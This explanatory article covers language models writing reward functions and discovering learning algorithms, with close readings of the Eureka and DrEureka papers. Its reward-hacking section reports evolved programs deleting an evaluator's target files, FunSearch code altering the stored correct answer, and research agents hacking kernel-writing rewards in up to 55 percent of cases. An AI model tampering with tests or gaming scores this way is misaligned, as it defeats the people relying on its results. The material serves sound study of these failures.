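# AI-written reward functions, training code and discovered learning algorithms

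## The parts of a training process that a machine can design

A neural network learns a task when a training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Designing that procedure means choosing what counts as doing well, how experience changes the weights, and which programs run the training on the chips. People made these choices for most of the field's history, but more recently researchers have begun to hand them to machines. Language models write the functions that score a robot's behaviour, automated searches look for new learning rules, and coding systems rewrite the low-level programs that large training runs spend their time executing.

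Researchers call the training of a learning procedure *meta-learning*. People are still involved in the process. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe human effort shifting from writing the algorithm to building the training environments and deciding which parts of the algorithm the machine may change.

### A robot that learns to walk

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Their set-up is small enough to examine part by part.

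The *environment* is a physics simulation, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, which runs thousands of copies of the robot at once on a single graphics chip. Fifty times per simulated second, each copy receives its velocities, its joint positions, the direction of gravity, its last action and 108 measurements of the ground around it. The *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions, is a neural network that turns these inputs into a target position for every joint. A robot that walks off the edge of its square of terrain starts next time on a harder square, and a robot that covers less than half the distance it should have starts on an easier one.

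The *reward function* is code that scores what the robot just did. Here it is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main term is exp(−‖x‖²/0.25), where x is the difference between the robot's target and actual horizontal velocity. A perfect match scores 1, and an error of half a metre per second scores about 0.37. Other terms penalize bouncing up and down, high joint torques and collisions, with weights from 4 down to 0.00002. One term rewards longer steps, partly because they look better.

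With these simple rewards, the robots always learned to trot, but often with a dragging leg or with the body too high or too low. Rudin and colleagues then searched by hand for better weights on the reward terms until the gait was fit for the physical robot.

### From reward to weights

Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. Take a loss L(w), a number that is low when a network with weights w does well. Its gradient ∇L(w) holds, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises. Training repeats one step many times:

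w ← w − α ∇L(w)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Each step normally uses a small batch of data, so the gradient is a noisy estimate.

The *optimizer* is the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights, and the formula above is the simplest one. The standard hand-designed optimizer is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced as a method that needs little memory and little tuning. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight therefore moves steadily when its gradient keeps the same sign and hardly moves when the sign keeps flipping. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still recommends the simplest optimizer with momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) as the baseline where performance on unseen data matters most.

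Nobody can supply the correct joint positions for a walking robot, so there is no obvious loss to use in the formula. *Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error instead. The policy acts with some randomness, the environment returns rewards, and training raises the expected total reward, in which later rewards usually count a little less than earlier ones. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. If more reward follows an action than the critic predicted, the action has a positive *advantage* and training makes it more likely; if less follows, training makes it less likely.

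The *update rule* is the procedure that turns this experience into changes in the policy and the predictions. The standard hand-designed one is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It starts from the problem that the experience came from the old policy and is a poor guide to a very different one. So PPO limits how far one update can go. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

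min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where clip holds r between the two bounds. Rudin and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose the old policy had a 10% chance of some action and the action went well. Training can profit from raising that chance to 12%, and beyond that the formula pays nothing more. Then the robots collect fresh experience under the new policy. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) still names PPO as a common baseline for legged robots, because it is simple to implement and copes well with large batches of parallel simulation.

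PPO's clip is one choice among many, so a machine can search for alternatives. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general family of update rules in which a "drift function" penalizes distance from the old policy. The function must never be negative, and at the old policy both its value and its slope must be zero. The clip corresponds to one such function, but any function that meets these conditions is a candidate, including a neural network.

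All of this runs on ordinary code, which resets fallen robots and collects batches. That code relies on *kernels*, low-level programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. They matter because training processes a large amount of data. Each update in the walking experiment used 24 steps from each of 4,096 robots, and training took 1,500 updates. That comes to about 34 days of simulated walking, which the run completed in under 20 minutes.

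### The inner loop and the outer loop

Everything so far belongs to the *inner loop*, which trains a model. An *outer loop* changes how that training is done and keeps the changes that score better. The inner loop is a function, w = f(D), that takes experience D and returns the weights w of a policy. Ordinary training keeps f fixed, while meta-learning gives f adjustable parts θ and changes them to increase the average reward that the resulting policies collect across a set of tasks.

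The outer loop needs its own score, the *fitness function*, and an *evaluator*, a program that runs each candidate, checks that it is valid and computes that score. Fitness is easy to confuse with reward because both are numbers that a search tries to increase. For the walking robot, the reward is the nine-term sum computed at every step. A sensible fitness would be the share of trials in which the finished policy crosses the terrain without the robot's body touching anything. Rudin and colleagues measured this share, but only as a test. An outer loop that designs reward functions would write a new sum, train a policy on it from scratch and then measure that share.

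The outer loop can quickly require a lot of computation, because one evaluation can be a complete inner training run. At 20 minutes each, a thousand candidates would take about two weeks on one graphics chip. Another drawback, which Beck and colleagues stress, is that a learning procedure fitted to one set of tasks may work worse on others. How well it carries over is called its *meta-generalization*.

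Outer loops search in three main ways.

*Evolution over programs* keeps a population of candidate programs. It changes some at random (swapping an operation or a constant), combines parts of others, and builds the next generation from those that score best. The method needs only a score from the evaluator, but most random edits are useless, and Goldie and colleagues say it usually takes thousands of evaluations. A related method evolves network weights by making many copies with random noise added, then shifting the weights towards the copies that scored well.

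*Gradients through the learning process*, or meta-gradients, apply gradient descent to the learning procedure itself. The outer loop lets the inner loop take some training steps, measures how well the result performs, and calculates backwards through those steps how each adjustable number in the procedure affected that performance. This shows which way to change each number, whereas evolution has only a score to work from. Over long runs, these gradients tend to explode or vanish, so researchers usually cut the calculation short, which gives a biased estimate of the procedure's long-term effects.

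The newest method is to have *a language model propose edits*. The model reads the code and scores of earlier candidates, then writes the next one. Its proposals are much better than random ones, and Goldie and colleagues report that these searches typically evaluate tens of algorithms. They also found that the model needs a working algorithm to start from. Many recent systems combine this method with evolution and are called *evolutionary coding systems*. A language model writes the edits, an evaluator scores them, and the best programs become the starting points for further edits. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) applies this approach to reinforcement learning, on the grounds that a learning algorithm is a program and can be edited like any other.

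### Changes to speed and changes to learning

A new reward function, loss or update rule is much harder to check than a faster kernel, even when the code is short. A faster kernel should return the same product of two matrices as the old one, apart from small rounding differences, and so leave the learned model unchanged. An engineer can check this by running both kernels on the same inputs. A new reward function, loss or update rule is meant to change the model, so there is no old output to match, and someone has to train with it and judge the result.

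Some changes look like the first kind but belong to the second. Rudin and colleagues spread the same amount of data per update across more robots. Training got faster, but each robot contributed a shorter stretch of walking to every update, and past a certain number of robots the policy's quality dropped sharply.

Their other example is a few lines of code that restart a robot after 20 simulated seconds, where few people would think to look for a learning rule. The critic has no clock among its inputs, so it cannot predict the restart. If the code treats a time-out like a fall, the critic learns from incorrect reward totals. Correcting this raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 percent. The standard software interface of the time did not distinguish time-outs from falls, and at least one popular library did not account for the difference.

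### Code and weights

An outer loop can produce readable code or network weights. For example, the optimizer Lion is a short program that a person can read line by line, while the optimizer VeLO is a neural network that takes in gradients and outputs weight changes. People can run experiments on VeLO to study how it behaves, but they can learn little from reading its own weights.

Goldie and colleagues compared neural networks with code for several parts of reinforcement learning. In a rating they acknowledge is subjective, they found algorithms written by a language model easy to interpret and neural networks almost impossible. Formulas that a program had fitted to imitate a network are also code, but they ranked in between because they tend to fill up with constants whose purpose nobody can guess.

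The networks were better at handling many inputs. One learned optimizer took about twenty, including how far training had progressed and how inactive a given neuron was. A network could handle these, but the language model could not use them well, even with an explanation of each, and many of its proposals crashed. This finding may not last, because the model was OpenAI's o3-mini, which much stronger ones have since replaced, and the comparison rests on a single meta-training run per algorithm. The general tension between using many inputs and being readable seems likelier to hold, because a rule that weighs twenty signals at once will be hard to read in any notation.

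### Reward hacking in both loops

*Reward hacking* means raising a score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, and assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

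An outer loop optimizes its score in the same way. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe how Karl Sims in 1994 evolved simulated creatures for average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping they would walk. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. If an outer loop ranked machine-written reward functions by how much reward the robots collected, a function that gave a million points for standing still would win, so the fitness has to come from something the candidate function doesn't control.

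That is hard to guarantee when the candidate is a program, because it runs on the same machine as the test. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the fitness function compared each program's output with target files, and an evolved program deleted the files. The test then gave every program a perfect score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar account from Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model evolves programs for mathematical problems. In his account, evolved code found the correct answer in memory and changed it to one that was easier to reach.

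Other hacks satisfy the evaluator's formula with a useless solution, without changing the evaluator itself. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports a search for code to balance load across the "experts", the separate sub-networks of a large model. One program got an excellent balance by giving 97 percent of the experts a weight of zero. Hacks were more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.

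Selection makes a hack worse because a candidate with an inflated score becomes the parent of many others. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the flaw can then spread until the rest of the search is meaningless, and uses a second AI agent to read every candidate and bar suspected hacks from becoming parents. The boat in the lagoon was only one bad policy, but a flawed learning rule that survives its outer loop affects every model that people later train with it.

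However, selecting on a score does not always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an outer loop that rewrites the software around a research agent and keeps the versions with better grades. The signal used by the outer loop is separate from the one the agent works towards. On 38 held-out test cases in kernel writing, the starting agent hacked the reward in 55 percent, a later version in 39 percent and a still later one in 32 percent. The grade did not measure hacking, and the experiment does not identify which rewrites lowered the rate.

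## Eureka: a language model writes reward code for simulated robots

Rudin and colleagues adjusted the weights of their walking robot's reward by hand until the gait was good enough, and most of the field works similarly. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said their rewards were sub-optimal. The paper's system, also called Eureka, uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, to do the trial and error. GPT-4 writes a reward function as Python code, a simulated robot trains on it, and GPT-4 revises the code based on the training results.

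### The reward design problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave this task a formal definition around 2010, which Ma and colleagues adopt. A reward design problem has four parts:

- M, the world: its possible states, the available actions, and the rule that leads from one state to the next.
- 𝓡, the set of reward functions to choose from.
- A, a learning algorithm. It takes a reward function R and returns A(R), a policy trained on R in the world M.
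- F, the fitness function, which gives any finished policy a single number.

The goal is to find

R* = argmax F(A(R)), over all R in 𝓡.

The designer can learn about F only by submitting finished policies to it, so a search has to try candidates and compare them.

For most robot-hand tasks, F is 1 when the hand succeeds and 0 otherwise. An untrained hand almost never succeeds, so training on F directly would give it almost nothing to learn from. A useful reward gives partial credit for progress, such as moving a fingertip closer to a handle. The best reward also depends on A, because a reward that works well with one learning algorithm, or one set of training settings, can fail with another.

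Attempts to automate the choice of reward are older than language models. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) recounts, Singh and colleagues tried every reward in a grid of candidates for a simple agent that could be hungry or thirsty. Later researchers evolved small reward programs, which took many evaluations, or tuned the weights of terms that people had written.

Language models first helped design rewards by filling in templates written by people. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) introduced L2R, a system that uses GPT-4 twice. GPT-4 first turns an instruction such as "stand up" into a description of the motion by filling the gaps in a template. It then turns that description into function calls that set the numbers in a ready-made reward. In one human-written reward term, −w·|h − ψ|, h is the height of the robot's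 body, and GPT-4 chooses the target height ψ and the weight w. A planning program then works out the robot's movements in real time, so a user can watch and ask for corrections. L2R reliably handled 90 percent of 17 tasks, compared with 50 percent for a system that combined ready-made skills. However, someone has to write the template and the reward terms for each new kind of robot.

### How Eureka searches

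Eureka gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code instead of a template. A script first cuts the code down to the part that computes what the robot observes, which tells GPT-4 which variables exist, such as the positions of the fingertips. The prompt leaves out any reward code that came with the environment. It also includes a short task description, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and general advice on writing rewards. GPT-4 is told that the function must return each component of the reward separately as well as the total.

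GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some crash, but writing 16 makes it likely that at least one will run. Even if each had an 80 percent chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3 percent. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

The evaluator trains one policy with PPO on each working candidate and computes its fitness. The language model then bases the next 16 candidates on the one with the highest fitness. After five iterations, the search returns the best reward function from any iteration. Ma and colleagues ran five searches from scratch for every task, for a total of 400 candidates per task (5 searches × 5 iterations × 16 candidates). One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics chips, using the same fast simulator as Rudin and colleagues.

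Reward functions written from the same prompt can differ greatly in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a round from a re-implementation of Eureka in which the model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

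Selection shows GPT-4 which candidate won, but not what is wrong with it. To help GPT-4 find the faults, Eureka uses what Ma and colleagues call *reward reflection*. It records the value of every reward component, and of the fitness, at ten points during training and adds these numbers to the next prompt as text. The prompt also explains how to read them. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes during training, the learning algorithm cannot optimize it as written, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it.

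One reward function for the simulated humanoid, for example, had an exponential term for speed and another for upright posture. During training the speed term grew from about 1 to about 204, while the posture term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the posture term was having little effect. It divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, which reduced the speed term at 5 metres per second from e⁵ ≈ 148 to e¹ ≈ 2.7. It also rescaled the posture term and added a penalty for using energy. The fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

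### Reading one reward function

Ma and colleagues show a reward function for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation, and three later edits to it. The original function is the sum of two terms.

The rotation term is exp(−20·d), where d measures how far the object's orientation is from the target. At d = 0.05, an error of about 52 degrees, the term equals exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. The first edit reduces the reward for poor orientations by raising the constant, which the code calls a temperature, from 20 to 30. The same error now gives exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22, while a perfect match still gives 1.

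The other term is meant to keep the fingers near the object. In the draft, it is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and the code adds it to the total. Since training raises the total, this draft rewarded the hand for being farther away. The error was small because 10 extra centimetres added 0.1, whereas the rotation term can add up to 1. The second edit replaces the distance with exp(−10 × distance), which is 1 at contact and 0.37 at 10 centimetres, so the term now increases as the nearest fingertip gets closer. Ma and colleagues present this edit as an example of changing a term's functional form and do not mention that it also corrects a sign error.

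The last edit adds an "angular velocity penalty", meant to discourage the hand from spinning the object too fast. The code applies it only when the speed v is above 0.5, and sets it to exp(−5·(v − 0.5)). The penalty is nearly 1 just above the threshold, but drops to 0.08 at a speed of 1 and 0.007 at 1.5. It almost disappears at high speeds, so once the object is over the threshold, the hand is penalized less for spinning it faster.

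GPT-4 made the same mistake in another example with the same hand, where the threshold was 5. Fitness rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after it added the faulty penalty. Each number comes from one training run, so the gain may be noise. But the search doesn't check whether a reward term does what its name describes, so it keeps a faulty term whenever the robot happens to score well with it.

### Measured against human-written rewards

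Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks come with the Isaac Gym simulator and range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 come from a benchmark for two robot hands and include opening a bottle and throwing an object from one hand to the other. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with the human-written ones in both benchmarks, which came from the researchers who designed the tasks.

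Fitness has a different unit in each Isaac task, so Ma and colleagues use a *human-normalized score*:

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

"Sparse" is the fitness a policy reaches when it trains directly on the fitness function. Suppose Sparse is 2, the human reward gives 6 and Eureka's reward gives 8. Eureka's gain over Sparse is 6 and the human reward's gain is 4, so Eureka scores 6/4 = 1.5. The human reward scores 1 by definition. For the two-handed tasks, the paper reports the plain success rate.

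According to the Eureka paper's abstract, the system's rewards "outperform expert human-engineered rewards" on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 percent. But in the results section, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83 percent, so the abstract's figure appears to count ties as wins.

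The 52 percent also depends on how Ma and colleagues handled the extreme scores that a few tasks had. They limited every task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. One reward for opening a cabinet drawer scored 11.98, which would count as 3 under this rule. The limit seems sensible, since a single task could otherwise dominate the average, but it makes the figure hard to relate to a robot's actual performance.

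The comparison is biased in both directions. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which disadvantages Eureka. But Eureka picked the best of 400 candidates using the same fitness function that was later used as the test, and the benchmark's designers may have stopped once their reward worked. Choosing the top scorer from single training runs also favours lucky runs. Ma and colleagues guarded against this by training five new policies on each final reward function and reporting the average.

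That precaution matters because chance strongly affects training results. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran Eureka's search on 17 of the tasks with a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a task where two hands must bring a kettle's spout to a bucket, five policies trained on the same final reward had an average success rate of 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.38. A search that tests each candidate with only one training run can easily discard a good reward or keep a bad one. The newer model also left some tasks largely unsolved. The policies opened a bottle 99 percent of the time but stacked blocks only 12 percent of the time.

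### Which parts of the method matter

To test whether iteration helps, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first drafts and kept the best. This did worse than two rounds of 16, which use the same number of candidates, so revising a good draft helped more than writing additional ones. With the weaker GPT-3.5, scores fell but still matched or exceeded those of the human-written rewards on most of the Isaac tasks.

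Removing reward reflection, so that GPT-4 saw only the fitness values, lowered the average normalized score on the Isaac tasks by 28.6 percent. The loss was larger for robots with many joints. The 28.6 percent figure is an average over the five independent searches, while the paper's other results use the best of the five, so the effect on the best search could be smaller.

Later work supports reflection more strongly than long searches. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests 30 design choices, some from published systems and some new, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, including giving the model summarized feedback and showing it the last four rounds of the conversation. Eureka shows GPT-4 only the latest winning reward function and its statistics, which Ma and colleagues found worked well in practice.

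Additional rounds improve the reward functions less and less. Liu and colleagues found that Eureka's large batches gave it a strong start, but its average performance then levelled off. On a task in which two hands pass an object between them, the best candidate from later rounds was much worse than the best from the first. They attribute this to rewriting the entire function each round, which can lose parts that worked. They were promoting a rival system that stores such parts for reuse, though its advantage on the manipulation tasks was modest (an average of 0.71 against 0.66). Another likely cause, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, is that most of these reward functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

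### Rewards that disagree with human ones

GPT-4 could in principle have reproduced the human rewards from its training data. Ma and colleagues think this unlikely, because both benchmarks came out around or after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. To check how similar the rewards were, they computed the Eureka and human rewards for the same situations from a robot's training and measured the correlation between them. On the Isaac tasks, the correlation was mostly weak, and weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative even though Eureka's reward produced the better policy.

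Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that run counter to human intuition, but one of their examples suggests that the explanation may be a coding error. The example is another reward for turning an object in the hand, with a normalized score of 1.45 and a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward. The code is supposed to reward fingertips for being close to the object. But it sets any fingertip distance over 10 centimetres to zero, so a distant fingertip earns the full closeness reward, and then subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is that far away. When the orientation term is 1, the hand earns 0.41 with all five fingertips 9 centimetres from the object and 0.5 with all five 11 centimetres away.

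That design has no obvious principle behind it. The penalty was presumably meant to keep the fingers close, but it only partly makes up for the error. The policy learned to turn the object anyway, probably because the reward rises again when the fingers come much closer. A better score than the human reward is good evidence that a reward function works with this robot and training set-up, but weaker evidence that its design contains an insight.

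The cabinet reward also correlates negatively with the human one, at −0.30, but it is easier to defend. Two of its terms, for reaching and grasping the handle, can never exceed 1. The remaining term is exp(20 × opening), which is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 when it is open far enough to count as a success. Nearly all of the reward therefore comes from opening the drawer, which is what people wanted, and the other two terms help the arm find the handle.

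### Spinning a pen

Ma and colleagues also tried pen spinning with a simulated five-fingered hand, a task that had no human-written reward to beat. They split the training into two stages, an approach known as *curriculum learning*. Eureka first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and they trained a policy with it. They then gave this policy a fixed sequence of orientations that together make one full spin, and continued training with the same reward. Each time the pen came close enough to one orientation, the next became the target.

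After the second stage of training, the hand spun the pen for many cycles in a row. With the same reward, a policy trained only on the first stage could not complete a single cycle, and neither could one trained on the spinning sequence from the start. Ma and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of rapid pen spinning with such a simulated hand. GPT-4 wrote the reward, but people devised the two stages and chose the sequence of orientations.

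### What people supplied

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka as working without human intervention, which is accurate for the search itself because nobody edits a reward or chooses a winner while it runs. GPT-4 works on only one of the four parts of the formal definition, the choice of R. People supplied the other three beforehand. They built the simulator that serves as the world M, including the list of variables that a reward may use. They tuned the settings of the learning algorithm A, which is PPO, for each task. They also wrote the fitness function F, with details such as how many radians from the target still count as a success.

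The fitness function F matters most, because it defines what the robot is supposed to do, even when it conflicts with the written instructions. For example, the official description that Eureka passes to GPT-4 for a task named DoorOpenInward describes the task as closing an open door. But F counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which means the door is open. A reward that trained the robot to follow the description would therefore score lower than one that trained it to open the door.

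Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs a fitness function that people can easily define. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) identifies this dependence on a human-engineered "oracle" as the key limitation to overcome. Some later systems don't need such a function. In one of them, RDA, a model that can interpret images rates how well the robot completed the task from frames of a video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found RDA less consistent than its rivals on assistive and humanoid tasks. It is much easier to tell from video whether a robot has pressed a button than whether it has properly bathed a patient in bed.

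People can also write the first draft of a reward. On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4's first reward with the human one, and the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task. In the kettle task, the human reward gave too small a bonus for bringing the spout to the bucket. With the spout 10 centimetres away and both hands in place, the bonus was 0.3, less than the deductions for how far the fingers still were from the handles. GPT-4 kept the same variables but raised the bonus to 4 and shrank the deductions. After this single revision, the success rate rose from 11 to 91 percent. This case fits Ma and colleagues' suggestion that people are good at knowing which variables matter but worse at turning them into a reward.

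### Feedback in words

For the running humanoid, the fitness function measures only progress towards a distant target, so a robot that gets there with an ugly or unstable gait still receives a full score. Ma and colleagues tried a version of Eureka in which a person's comments replace both the fitness function and the automatic statistics. In each round, GPT-4 writes one reward function, a policy trains on it, and the person watches the result and describes in everyday language what is wrong.

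The first policy moved in forward squat jumps, and the person asked for running. The second alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck. The third hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then revised the reward function to stop the hopping, but also dropped the penalty for a low torso that it had added a round earlier. The person asked GPT-4 to restore it, and the fifth reward function was the final one.

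Ma and colleagues then showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had no part in the research. One was of this humanoid, and the other was of the humanoid trained on the best reward from ordinary Eureka. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, which ran somewhat slower but had a steadier, safer-looking gait. The study is small and covers one behaviour of one robot, but it is a clear case of people preferring the policy with lower fitness.

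The comments corrected the robot's behaviour more reliably than they corrected the reward code. From the second round on, the reward includes a penalty for having both feet off the ground. But according to the simulator's list of observations, the line that computes this penalty reads two joint forces instead of the foot sensors. It also sums its count over all the simulated robots, so every robot gets the same deduction whether or not it jumps. The penalty therefore could not have discouraged jumping, yet it remained in the final version. The missing torso penalty was easier to spot because a whole block of code was gone.

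## DrEureka: machine-written rewards on real robots, and how such rewards fail

Eureka trained robots only in simulation, where a strange gait does no damage. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to physical robots. GPT-4 writes the reward function and then chooses how to vary the simulated physics during training. The trained policy runs on the physical robot without further learning.

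### Why a good simulated policy can fail on hardware

A simulator only approximates the real world. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the motors weaker, and a robot whose policy was trained with a single set of values can fall over when they change. A common remedy is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulated physics during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. Engineers usually choose the ranges by hand. Ranges that are too narrow leave the policy fragile, and ranges that are too wide can stop it from learning the task.

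A simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. Eureka selects reward functions by their fitness in simulation, so it tends to favour ones that don't penalise such behaviour.

In the notation of the reward design problem, DrEureka looks for a reward function R and a distribution 𝒯 over physical conditions that maximize

F*(A(M, 𝒯, R)),

where F* is the policy's fitness in the real world. The policy trains in the simulator M, and the search never gets to measure F*.

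### How DrEureka prepares a policy for the real world

DrEureka starts by running Eureka with a *safety instruction* added to the prompt. One task was to make the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run forward at 2 metres per second. Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot. They asked for a torso height near 0.34 metres, a level body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4's final reward function multiplies five factors:

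exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5·|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5·g) · L · exp(−0.1·d)

Here v is the forward speed, h the torso height, g the tilt of the body and d the change from the previous action. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. A robot that runs at the right speed with its torso 10 centimetres too low keeps only exp(−0.5), or 61 percent, of the reward. Because the factors multiply, speed cannot make up for a joint beyond its limit, as it could in a weighted sum.

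DrEureka then tests how much physical variation the resulting policy tolerates. It changes one quantity at a time, such as friction or added weight, and runs the policy in the altered simulator without retraining it, so the test takes little compute. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still meets a success criterion become the bounds for that quantity. For the Go1, this narrowed the range of shifts in the robot's centre of mass from ±10 to ±0.1, and the range of changes in gravity from ±10 to ±1. The test cannot detect combinations that make the policy fail, such as a slippery floor together with a heavy load.

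Finally, GPT-4 reads these bounds and chooses the ranges for training, giving a reason for each. In one example the bounds for friction were 0 and 10, and GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5 to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. It allowed small changes in gravity to imitate gentle slopes. GPT-4 writes 16 sets of ranges, and PPO trains a policy on each. The policies' simulated scores are not comparable because each policy trained under different physics, so Ma and colleagues tested all 16 on the physical robot.

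### The quadruped and the hand against human designs

On a 5-metre indoor track, policies trained with an existing human-designed reward and human-chosen ranges averaged 1.32 metres per second. DrEureka's 16 configurations averaged 1.66, and the best reached 1.83. The average is the fairer comparison, since nobody could know which configuration was best until all 16 had run. Ma and colleagues also report gains of 34 percent in speed and 20 percent in distance across several surfaces, but they ran only the best policy on the additional surfaces. The human-designed reward was also broader, training the robot to follow a range of commanded speeds, whereas DrEureka's was written for 2 metres per second alone.

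Most of the gain seems to come from the physics ranges rather than the reward. With DrEureka's reward and the human-chosen ranges, the robot averaged 1.35 metres per second, almost the same as with the full human design. But the machine-written reward was easier to train with. In simulation, training with the human reward made little progress unless the target speed rose gradually, and GPT-4's reward did not need this.

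GPT-4 chose good ranges only after the tolerance test had given it bounds. Without those bounds, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that Ma and colleagues considered them dangerous, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorized the published human ranges. GPT-4's choices within the bounds did better than random ones, which gave 0.98 metres per second.

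The second comparison used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand that had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible without seeing it. The human-designed policy turned the cube 3.24 radians, about half a turn. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians, and the best reached 9.39, about one and a half turns. But DrEureka's policies held the cube for an average of 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it.

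The best policy's lead probably comes partly from how the two rewards treat speed. The human reward stops increasing at 0.25 radians per second, or 5 radians in 20 seconds. The fitness function has the same limit, but GPT-4's reward keeps increasing beyond it. The best DrEureka policy averaged 0.47 radians per second.

### Removing the safety instruction

Ma and colleagues also ran the Go1 search without the safety instruction, then trained one policy on the reward written with the instruction and one on the reward written without it, both without domain randomization. In simulation, the policy trained on the reward written without the instruction was faster, at 1.83 metres per second against 1.70. On the physical robot, it fell on its face at the starting line and scored 0, while the other policy averaged 1.21 metres per second.

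The reward code explains the fall fairly well. Without the instruction, GPT-4 wrote a sum of three terms, for forward speed, smooth actions and slow rotation of the body. None of them involves height or joint limits. The simulated robot learned to run with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground, which this reward does not directly penalize.

The safety instruction given to GPT-4 named torso height, orientation, smoothness and joint limits, and the resulting reward has a factor for each. The experiment therefore shows the value of an engineer's knowledge about walking robots, written as a few sentences instead of code. It doesn't show that GPT-4 would think of these requirements after a general request for safety.

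### Walking on a yoga ball

Ma and colleagues had the Go1 balance on a 34-inch yoga ball, a task with no existing human design. The simulator could only model the ball as a rigid sphere, so they told GPT-4 that the real one was bouncy and would deform. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds. A person held a leash level with its body to keep it in a safe area, taking care not to pull it upwards. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot stayed on the ball for more than four minutes while crossing grass, pavements and wooden bridges. It also recovered when someone kicked the ball.

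In effect, the reward function GPT-4 wrote gives the robot a steady reward for not falling off the ball. One term gives up to 2 points for keeping its feet near the top of the ball, using the formula 2·exp(−distance/5), and a foot half a metre from the top still earns 90 percent of the maximum. The height term stays at about 1.5 as long as the torso is above the ball and drops to zero when it is not. The reward therefore matches the fitness function, which measures how long the robot stays on.

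### How machine-written rewards fail

DrEureka's failed gait is one example of a reward that omits something important. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for recurring mistakes in rewards written by language models, mainly in MiniGrid, a collection of small simulated puzzles. In one puzzle, DoorKey, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment rewards only the finished task, so a language model writes bonuses for partial progress. Most of the experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic.

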